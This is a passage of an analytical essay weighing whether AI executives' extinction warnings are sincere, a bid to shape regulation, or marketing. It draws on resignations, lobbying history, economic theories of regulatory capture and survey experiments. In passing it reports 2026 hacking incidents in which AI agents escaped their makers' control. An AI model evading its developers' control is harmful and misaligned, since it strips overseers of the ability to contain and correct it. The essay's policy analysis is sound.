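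The SAFE AI Act shows the influence of the warnings most clearly. According to Hashim and colleagues, it is the first bill to directly address the speed of AI development, which AI company employees had raised in their July letter and Amodei had raised in September. Beyer, who had hoped in September that the warnings would sway his colleagues, co-wrote the bill. The warnings probably also contributed to the accord of 29 September, since Trump had dismissed the issue as a hoax two weeks earlier.

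The decision to drop the plan to override state laws looks more like a result of politics. Safety advocates and some Democrats had disliked that part of the FRONTIER Act from the start, and the revised bill came after Democrats had won the midterms. Bernie Sanders said that AI had been a major campaign issue across the country, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. Polls had shown strong support for safety rules well before the election, but that support had not led to a vote in Congress.

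The American laws passed so far mostly require companies to publish plans, report accidents and, in Illinois, hire auditors. None limits how capable a model can be or how quickly a company can build the next one. Legislators in California and New York voted to prohibit unreasonably dangerous releases, but neither prohibition became law. Disclosure requirements were easier to agree on, partly because the leading companies already published safety frameworks and had less to lose from a law requiring them.

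## The case that the warnings are sincere

Jacob Coxon's resignation probably moved members of Congress partly because he seemed sincere. The sincerity of the heads of the AI companies is harder to establish. The case for it rests on four claims: they feared AI before they had AI products to sell, they give the same warnings in private, scientists with nothing to gain from the companies agree with them, and employees have resigned over the danger. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest recent version of this argument in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), where he calls theories that the warnings are a corporate ploy "clearly false".

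### Before there was anything to sell

Alexander points to a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei debates strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could wipe out humanity. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and had never worked for a technology company. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. He asks for much the same thing in his September 2026 essay. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines at the end of his doctoral thesis in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind.

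Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made public Altman's private emails to him from that year. In May, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory to build the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

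Altman had little reason to expect the public to read these emails, which makes them better evidence of his sincerity than an interview. But he was writing to a billionaire who already feared AI and whose money he wanted, so he had a reason to appear to share that fear.

Later records from the case show other motives besides the fear. In September 2017, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. He said OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is AI that matches people in all areas), and that Musk's terms would let him become the dictator. He also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. In his diary that autumn, another exhibit, Brockman asked what would get him to $1 billion. A policy adviser whom Amodei had hired told the New Yorker, in a passage Alexander quotes, that when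 he presented a plan to avoid an arms race, Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win.

Altman's first emails about the danger came seven years before ChatGPT was released, so OpenAI's founders did not invent the danger to sell ChatGPT. The early record is weaker evidence of what Altman believes now. In November 2023, six months after signing the extinction statement, he told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct.

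### What they say in private

Writing about his former bosses on 8 September, Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. If he is right, their public warnings understate their real views, whereas people using fear to sell a product would probably exaggerate.

Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. VandeHei and Allen talked to dozens of people inside the AI companies over several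 months and found them increasingly spooked.

Hubinger's post is the most persuasive of these. Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, and it was about to offer its shares to the public when the man in charge of working on the problem announced that Anthropic had no solution. That is hard to explain as salesmanship, although a sceptic could answer that such frankness is part of Anthropic's appeal.

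Coxon's claim is weaker, because he named nobody and had been at Anthropic for only four months, after a longer spell at OpenAI. Statements made inside a company can also be self-interested, since an executive who wants talented people to work long hours has a reason to tell them that the fate of the world depends on their work.

### Scientists outside the companies

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for the research behind modern AI, and both now warn that it could cause human extinction. Hinton called a 10% chance reasonable in a BBC interview the day after Coxon resigned, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Alexander is right that Bengio, a professor in Montreal, was not affiliated with a major AI company, but wrong to say the same of Hinton, who worked at Google for a decade until he left in 2023 to speak more freely.

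In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics by Alexander's account. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the previous year's edition, the share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question's wording, so these are loose estimates. Researchers who worry about extinction may also have been more willing to answer.

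Other specialists have vouched for the executives. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the theory that the warnings are a corporate stunt is "demonstrably false", since the concerns are decades old (openparliament.ca). He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. Paul Christiano, who used to run safety work at the US government's AI testing center, also thought the risk meaningful, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). A senior Pentagon official, however, dismissed the same warnings as a "doom loop".

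Bengio's agreement removes a reason to suspect Altman's sincerity, though it doesn't prove that he is sincere. If only people with AI to sell feared AI, their motives would be the obvious explanation. But half of a large group of academics report a similar fear, so it is unremarkable when an executive reports it too. The outsiders also have some interests of their own. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI, and in October 2026 he wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero would probably have received less if the public had taken the danger less seriously.

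### People who left

Employees who resign over safety give something up, and Coxon's case is unusually clear. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial stake in the industry. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but was worried about what competition would push it to do.

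Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about ten days earlier to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an accident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. Daniel Kokotajlo had risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares, though OpenAI later dropped the condition.

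Employees who stay can only say what they would give up. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote in September that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. He gave up nothing by writing this, since no one had offered him that trade, and Zeteo reasonably asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic's share sale had made them rich.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI supports the case for sincerity less than people usually assume. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". His main complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was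 that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted the layers of safeguards that nuclear plants and airlines use. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Robinson was evidently sincere. But trial and error is a strange method for a company whose leaders think a single failure might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it. His account is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders do not believe their own warnings, or that they believe them but do not base the launch schedule on them.

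### Why would they build it?

The most natural objection to the claim that the warnings are sincere is that someone who really thought a product might kill everyone would stop making it. Many who fear AI share this intuition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, wrote that anyone helping to build such a thing needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

The usual reason is the one in Altman's email of May 2015, that somebody will build it anyway, and less carefully. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 22% if their company stays out of the race and 20% if it takes part. With eight billion people at risk, taking part would seem to save 160 million lives on average. The argument depends only on the difference between the two percentages, so by this reasoning even a very high estimate of the danger is no reason to stop.

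Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues that a company that takes the danger seriously should not "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the policy he abbreviates as SURA. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the companies that take the danger seriously to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can stop together shortly before reaching superintelligence, use their lead for safety research, and release their system just before less careful rivals catch up. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and take more risks. Decker, whose post was sponsored by an AI company, also thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years.

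One criticism of this reply is that a new competitor may speed up the race it hopes to make safer. Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, and OpenAI has since had to compete with a company at least as capable. If entering the race raised the chance of catastrophe from 18% to 20%, the executive's calculation would count against entering, and nobody can measure the difference.

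Every competitor can also reason the same way. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argued that Alexander's thoughtful plan amounts in practice to the crude nationalist one, in which we are the good guys and so must get there first. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to judge a strategy by what happens when everyone adopts it, and this one produces a race. Alexander replied that his first choice was still a pause agreed by everyone, including governments (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

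Companies also have options between racing and giving up. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, proposed that one company stop developing more capable models, move the researchers doing that work to safety and to improving existing products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. Irving conceded that the plan would require companies to act on ambiguous evidence, such as signs that a rival has really stopped, and that they are bad at this.

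### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October, Bengio made the argument to the companies' employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He rejected the claim that America must build superintelligence before China does, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. In his view, no company and neither country was prepared to build superintelligence safely. Two weeks earlier, he had told the UN Security Council that the companies admit the risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

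Bengio accepted that employees have real reasons to stay, since they can see and influence things that outsiders can't. But he thought their work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes came second to releasing the next model. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and kept their heads down, trying to make their own part of it safe.

If every worried employee took this advice and quit, the least worried people would be left building frontier AI. Alexander opposes mass resignations partly for that reason, because his plan depends on good safety teams at the leading companies. Mowshowitz answers that quitting publicly is effective. Coxon's resignation gives that view some support, since senators responded within a day, but it would have been much less newsworthy if hundreds of others had already quit.

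Alexander, Mowshowitz and Bengio all think AI could kill everyone, and none of them runs a company that builds frontier models, yet they disagree about whether conscientious people should help to build it. Whoever is right, an executive could share their belief and keep building, so the decision to build is weak evidence of bad faith. How a company builds is better evidence. Irving's pause would let a company test its rivals while limiting its own losses. Companies have made some sacrifices for safety, but none had tried a pause on those terms by early November.

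### Recruited believers and convenient beliefs

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired most of its early employees from the community already worried about AI. The company had a safety team before it had a product. So when its researchers say they fear extinction, they are partly explaining why they took the job. Hubinger and Marks also lead safety research, a career that would make little sense to someone who thought AI was harmless.

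This does not make them insincere, but it limits what their sincerity shows about their employers. A cynical chief executive would gladly hire true believers, because they work hard for the mission and defend the company convincingly in public. Marks's remark that senior people worry most is the best answer to this suspicion. But many of Anthropic's most senior people came from the same community, and the company has grown to more than 5,000 employees, most of whom have said nothing in public about extinction.

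A belief can be both sincere and convenient. Bengio says that for years he minimized his colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. His convenient belief was that AI was safe, which seems to count in favor of executives who say it isn't.

The executives believe both that AI might kill everyone and that the world is safer if their own company builds it. The first belief is unpleasant, but the second lets them keep their jobs, their influence and their very valuable shares. The second also depends on a guess about rivals that no one can check. Coxon told Mills that people at Anthropic sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Sutskever's 2017 letter to Musk shows the same distrust at OpenAI, where the founders feared what Google would do with AGI and then what one another would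 do.

The early writings, the emails and the resignations are good evidence for the first belief, at least among Anthropic's leaders and many researchers, but much weaker evidence for the second. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

### Sincere people can be wrong

The biologists who warned about gene splicing were sincere, and several of them soon decided that they had overstated the danger. Bengio was sincere both when he was unworried about AI and when he later warned about it, so he has been wrong at least once. He, Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award and know the field about as well as anyone, but LeCun, who now runs his own AI company, says he isn't worried.

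Agreement among believers also counts for less when they learned the idea from the same place. Many of the people who now warn about AI read the same books and blogs in the 2010s, and Anthropic and OpenAI hired from the same small circle, so their agreement does not mean that each of them tested the argument independently.

If a researcher is sincere, the warning cannot be dismissed as a lie, but sincerity does not show that people who build AI models can forecast what much more powerful ones will do. The biologists could test part of their warning in the laboratory. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 were a similar test for AI, and they confirmed the fear that agents can escape their makers' control. Hubinger's 10% estimate concerns systems that do not exist yet, and it could have been reasonable even if humanity is still here in 2036.

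## The case that the warnings are meant to shape regulation

A company can sincerely fear its own product and still profit from the rules it asks for. Critics who think AI companies issue warnings to shape regulation make three accusations. Some say the warnings lead to rules that hurt smaller companies and the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Others say the warnings let the leading companies write the rules. A third group says talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

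These accusations partly conflict. A company that wants strict rules to burden its competitors should welcome legislation, while one that wants to distract lawmakers from present harms is trying to avoid legislation. A company could have both motives if it wanted strict rules for other companies' models and light ones for its own, but evidence for one accusation may not support the others.

### Why an industry might ask for regulation

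In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" rather than to protect the public. Established firms prefer rules that keep newcomers out over cash from the government, because they would have to share the cash with every newcomer. The board that regulated American airlines, for example, had not let any new major carrier start since the board was created in 1938.

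Stigler tested the theory on states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, which suggests that lawmakers considered road damage as well as lobbying.

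Economists now call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. An essay in ProMarket argues that he overclaimed by saying regulation works this way "as a rule". The economist Sam Peltzman defended a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes. He noted that even rules that make people safer can favor large firms. Large drug companies can more easily afford the trials that regulators require, and many small banks closed after Congress tightened banking rules in 2010.

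Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a firm can gain from a rule that also costs it money. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), they observed that a compulsory product standard might shut out competitors while being "virtually costless" to the leading firm. Suppose a standard adds $1 to a small rival's cost of making each item and 10 cents to the leader's. If the rivals then make less and the market price rises by 50 cents, the leader earns 40 cents more on every item it was already selling. In general, the strategy pays if

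Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is the rise in the price the leader can charge for its existing output, and ΔAC is the rise in its own average cost. The rivals don't have to go out of business. But the price can't rise much if customers can easily do without the product or buy a substitute that the rule doesn't cover.

In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), Salop and Scheffman listed lobbying for regulation among the ways a firm can raise its rivals' costs. They also showed that such strategies could either harm the public or benefit it by shifting production from an inefficient firm to an efficient one.

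Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described the politics in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the closures shut down their legal competition. Yandle had become interested in such alliances in the 1970s while reviewing proposed federal rules. He was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would get rid of expensive regulations.

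In Yandle's story, the Baptists sincerely support a ban on Sunday liquor sales, and the bootleggers profit from it. So the evidence that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI sincerely fear AI doesn't refute the accusation that their companies would gain from regulation. If the critics are right, Anthropic plays both roles. However, the bootleggers were already breaking the law and could ignore the ban, while AI companies would have to obey the rules they ask for. Whether they would gain depends on how much those rules would cost them and their competitors.

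### What compliance costs do to smaller companies

In October 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, and Fortune (2026) described the supposed method as using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow.

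Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning research team, made a similar argument about the whole industry. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter to readers of The Batch, he wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to put "large regulatory burdens on competitors", including developers of open-weight models. Ng runs a fund that builds AI startups, so he and Sacks both have an interest in protecting the kind of company they say regulation would hurt.

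Suppose a law makes every AI company spend $5 million a year on safety reports, audits and lawyers, whatever its size. The amount is invented, but it shows why small firms fear fixed costs, and how much an exemption for companies earning less than $500 million changes:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | None |
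| $100 million | 5% | None |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without the exemption, the law would do what Sacks and Ng fear. A startup earning $10 million would lose half its revenue, while the largest company would lose a negligible share. With the exemption, the startup pays nothing, and the heaviest burden falls on companies that have just crossed the threshold. They pay 1% of their revenue, a share a hundred times larger than the largest company's. That is a real disadvantage, but it is unlikely to put a company of that size out of business.

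A fixed cost of this kind also does little to help the leader unless it drives a competitor out or deters one from starting. In Salop and Scheffman's argument, rivals cut back because each item costs them more to make. A $5 million compliance bill is the same however many customers a company has, so it doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the earlier theory concentrated on costs that rise with output, such as wages. A fixed cost is most likely to close small companies, but the threshold exempts them.

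California's SB 53 and New York's law both use a $500 million threshold. Amodei answered Sacks a week after the October post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). According to The Decoder, Amodei defended SB 53 partly on the grounds that it would affect only companies above that threshold. He had told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

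Stigler's theory allows for such exemptions. He argued that regulation gives small firms more influence over an industry, because politicians listen to them. When the government rationed cheap imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. SB 53's threshold spares startups, which is good evidence that the law does not protect Anthropic from them, but it says little about whether Anthropic is generous, since lawmakers might have insisted on a threshold anyway.

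### Model size, delays and open weights

A revenue threshold can protect startups, but SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, didn't use one. It would have covered developers that spent more than $100 million training a very large model. A startup could raise that much from investors while earning almost nothing. The hypothetical $5 million cost would be very large relative to such a startup's revenue, but less than 5% of its training spending.

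Waiting for approval could cost a startup far more than doing the paperwork. If a company spends $20 million a month and a regulator takes six months to approve its first model, it spends $120 million while it waits. An established company could keep selling its older models in the meantime. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal and Amodei's June 2026 proposal, which would let the government block unsafe models, therefore give critics a better argument than SB 53 does. The cost to a startup would depend on how quickly the regulator worked and which models it had to examine.

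Developers of open-weight models might be unable to meet some safety rules at any price. A developer can monitor users, add safeguards and withdraw a model while it runs only on the developer's own servers, but not once people have downloaded copies. A law that required continuing control over every copy would amount to a ban on open weights.

Such a ban could hurt startups even if they were exempt from it. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Sacks pointed out that Thinking Machines, a startup led by Mira Murati, and the coding company Cursor had built on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5. He said that labeling Chinese models as stolen technology would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. The dispute suggests that Anthropic has a commercial reason to oppose these models, but because it concerned intellectual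 property, it doesn't suggest that the company's warnings about catastrophe are a pretext.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* connects the two more directly. It treats restrictions on open models as the first pillar of Amodei's safety plan, and compares the plan to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for generic drug makers. The comparison fits Salop and Scheffman's condition, because the leading companies can't raise prices much while customers can download a cheap alternative. But someone with no shares in Anthropic could also worry about a dangerous model that nobody can recall. Both arguments support the same rule, as they did for the bootleggers and the Baptists, so we can't tell from Amodei's support which one moved him.

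### Who writes the rules

Some critics want AI regulation and object mainly to the companies' part in designing it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Warnings can increase a company's influence because they describe dangers that outsiders find hard to assess. A legislator who hears that a model might escape its makers' control will want advice from people who have worked with such models, and many of those people work for the companies. The organizations that are supposed to check the companies face the same shortage of independent experts. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sacks questioned the independence of METR, an outside evaluator. Joe Benton's move from Anthropic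 to METR shows why an evaluator may struggle to find experts with no past ties to the industry, though it does not show that METR is biased.

Other people can also profit from writing the rules. Ng complained that a prominent supporter of SB 1047 had a conflict of interest, because new laws would help a business that sold compliance services to AI companies.

The companies have clearly influenced legislation, but they have not controlled it. The bills in Congress by December 2026 were tougher than Anthropic's leaked draft, and Philip Morris had to accept picture warnings in the tobacco law it had helped to write. Stigler expected this, writing that regulation brings powerful outsiders into an industry's decisions. A company that asks for a law gives legislators, competitors and campaigners an opening to add provisions it would not have chosen.

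### Opposition to bills and hostility from politicians

The claim that AI companies want strict regulation to protect their lead often doesn't fit their behavior. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while Altman was calling for regulation elsewhere. Their opposition makes it hard to believe that they welcome any rule that is expensive to follow.

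A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would support only rules that hurt those rivals more. SB 1047 was aimed at the largest developers, so a self-interested company had good reason to oppose it. Critics therefore risk explaining both support and opposition as self-interest. Their theory is more useful when it predicts which terms a company will seek. A self-interested company would be likely to ask for duties it already meets, protection from liability, and limits on kinds of product it doesn't sell. Anthropic sells access to its models without releasing their weights, so its position on open weights is better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation.

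The warnings have also antagonized some in the government that would have to grant any favors. Sacks, who by September 2026 had left his White House post but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic". According to Constantin, he said that if OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to avoid building superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. He accused companies of seeking antitrust relief "so you can form a cartel", and preferred to let lawsuits and the market discipline them. Fortune quoted another complaint, that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and increased opposition to the data centers the industry needs.

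Anthropic could foresee the hostility to its warnings. When Amodei asked for compulsory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) immediately predicted new accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance. A company interested only in winning over the Trump administration would probably have changed the subject. But the warnings may have been a strategy that failed, or Anthropic may have hoped for more from state legislatures or a later Congress. The hostility shows that the warnings hurt Anthropic politically, which makes a purely tactical explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

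Ng also wrote that the motives behind any particular person's actions "are hard to guess", so he preferred to argue about what a policy would do. A rule that harmed open-weight developers for little gain in safety would be bad even if Amodei had proposed it sincerely.

### Whether extinction draws attention from present harms

The fullest recent version of the diversion argument is *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published in April 2026 by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril argued that cigarette makers in the 1950s cast doubt on the evidence of harm, whereas AI executives "shift attention towards potential threats", so that current problems look small and their companies look like the only ones able to control the technology.

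Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union. When the European Commission listed the risks of AI in 2021, it did not include societal collapse. In a speech in September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry leaders' statement about extinction, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States. Kayser-Bril says that a few months later von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

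The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it doesn't establish the cause. ChatGPT also appeared between 2021 and 2023 and gave officials their own reasons to think about more powerful systems. The final act, adopted in 2024, kept rules on discrimination in areas such as hiring and credit, and added duties for the largest general-purpose models. In November 2025, more than two years after the speech, the Commission formally proposed delaying some of the rules, saying this would reduce the burden on business. Kayser-Bril also cites the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, but the heads of the leading AI companies had not signed it.

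Other critics worry that the warnings distract from present harms, but don't allege that this is deliberate. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps that each need evidence. Talk of extinction would have to produce some effect, such as more investment in AI, and that effect would have to take attention from present harms. Talk of extinction may not have caused the investment, because ChatGPT could have increased both investment and fear.

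Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the warnings distract ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks and a third read five about its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

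Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how serious it would be. Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Capability ratings for immediate harms, such as bias or misinformation, rose rather than fell, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

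One result in the second experiment supported the diversion argument. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. With the same correction, this result narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily have been chance. Across all its groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

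The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about discrimination or job losses. They can't show the effect of years of such headlines, and they did not compare warnings from AI companies with warnings from anyone else. In message tests, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that people respond more to nearby harms such as job losses and damage to mental health, and they argue that extinction warnings have not led to sustained public action. If they are right, the warnings are a poor way to distract the public, though a company that wanted to avoid regulation might be content with fear that leads to no action.

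Lawmakers are harder to study than survey respondents because they have to choose which dangers to address. A committee that spends a day on rogue AI can't spend that day on biased hiring software, whereas a survey respondent can rate every danger as serious. Companies can also lobby legislators privately and offer to help them draft bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but says it leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. Researchers would have to track hearings, budgets and staff time before and after the warnings to find out.

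Britain's House of Lords said that fears about threats to human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

American lawmakers have also kept passing laws on present harms. In May 2025, Trump signed a federal law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Congress has passed no law on catastrophic risk. Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, partly to protect children, two weeks after he signed SB 53. Legislators might have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, but in these cases they acted on present harms at about the same time as on catastrophic risk, or sooner.

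## The case that the warnings are marketing

A frightening warning could make money for an AI company even if no legislator acted on it. Only a very powerful technology could end humanity, so an executive who warns of extinction implies that the company has built one or soon will. Listeners who think the company can control the technology may then want to invest in the company, buy from it or work for it.

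Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argued that the most valuable companies in history need to sell the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could wipe out humanity. If AI can end civilization, he joked, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He thought the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speakers intend them to.

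The inference works best on people who think AI is powerful but won't kill anyone, because they hear the warning as mostly good news about the product. People who accept the whole warning may want nothing to do with the company, and people who think it is nonsense learn nothing from it about what the product can do.

### Investors, customers and recruits

Investors are probably the easiest audience to win over with such warnings, because they are paying for profits that may be years away, and a technology that could transform the world suggests large ones. In 2024, Axios reported Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity alongside the $7.3 billion he had raised for Anthropic. Axios editor Scott Rosenberg pointed out that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia both assume that AI is enormously powerful, which flatters its makers. But Amodei had also said that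 things would go "really, really great" if AI did not destroy humanity, and investors may have been paying for that part of the forecast.

Consumers seem much less likely to respond to the warnings, and AI companies apparently don't think danger would help sell their products in television commercials. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The ones he describes show AI organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter.

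Business customers have more reason to care about how capable a model is. A bank's head of security who reads that a new model can break into almost any computer system may want to use it before criminals do.

Warnings could also attract staff, since some researchers want to work on the most advanced models and others want to make them safe. They could equally put people off, as Bengio hoped his letter would.

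The same warning might please a company's investors and frighten its users, and the balance differs between companies. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, while OpenAI depends more on the public's use of ChatGPT, so alarming the public would probably hurt Anthropic less than OpenAI.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product's power but presents that power as frightening. Belshaw writes in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* that the writer Cory Doctorow applied the idea to Meta. Doctorow mocked the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg pitches to investors, meaning the exaggerated claim that Meta can make people buy almost anything. A critic who accuses Meta of controlling people's minds helps the company advertise by repeating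 that claim.

Journalists and campaigners could promote AI companies by repeating their warnings without checking what the models can do. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel later complained that academic critics would rather study the latest hyped technology than technologies that already hurt people.

The term fits AI executives less well, because they are the sellers. It also assumes that the seller is exaggerating. If a model can break into a hospital's computers, a critic who repeats the warning gives useful information, even if it also helps the maker's sales. Whether the accusation is fair therefore depends on how dangerous the product is, which outsiders can partly check in the two cases where a company held a model back.

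### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam. None of these was a catastrophic risk. OpenAI published a version 8% of the size, according to MIT Technology Review, and gave some news outlets a demonstration.

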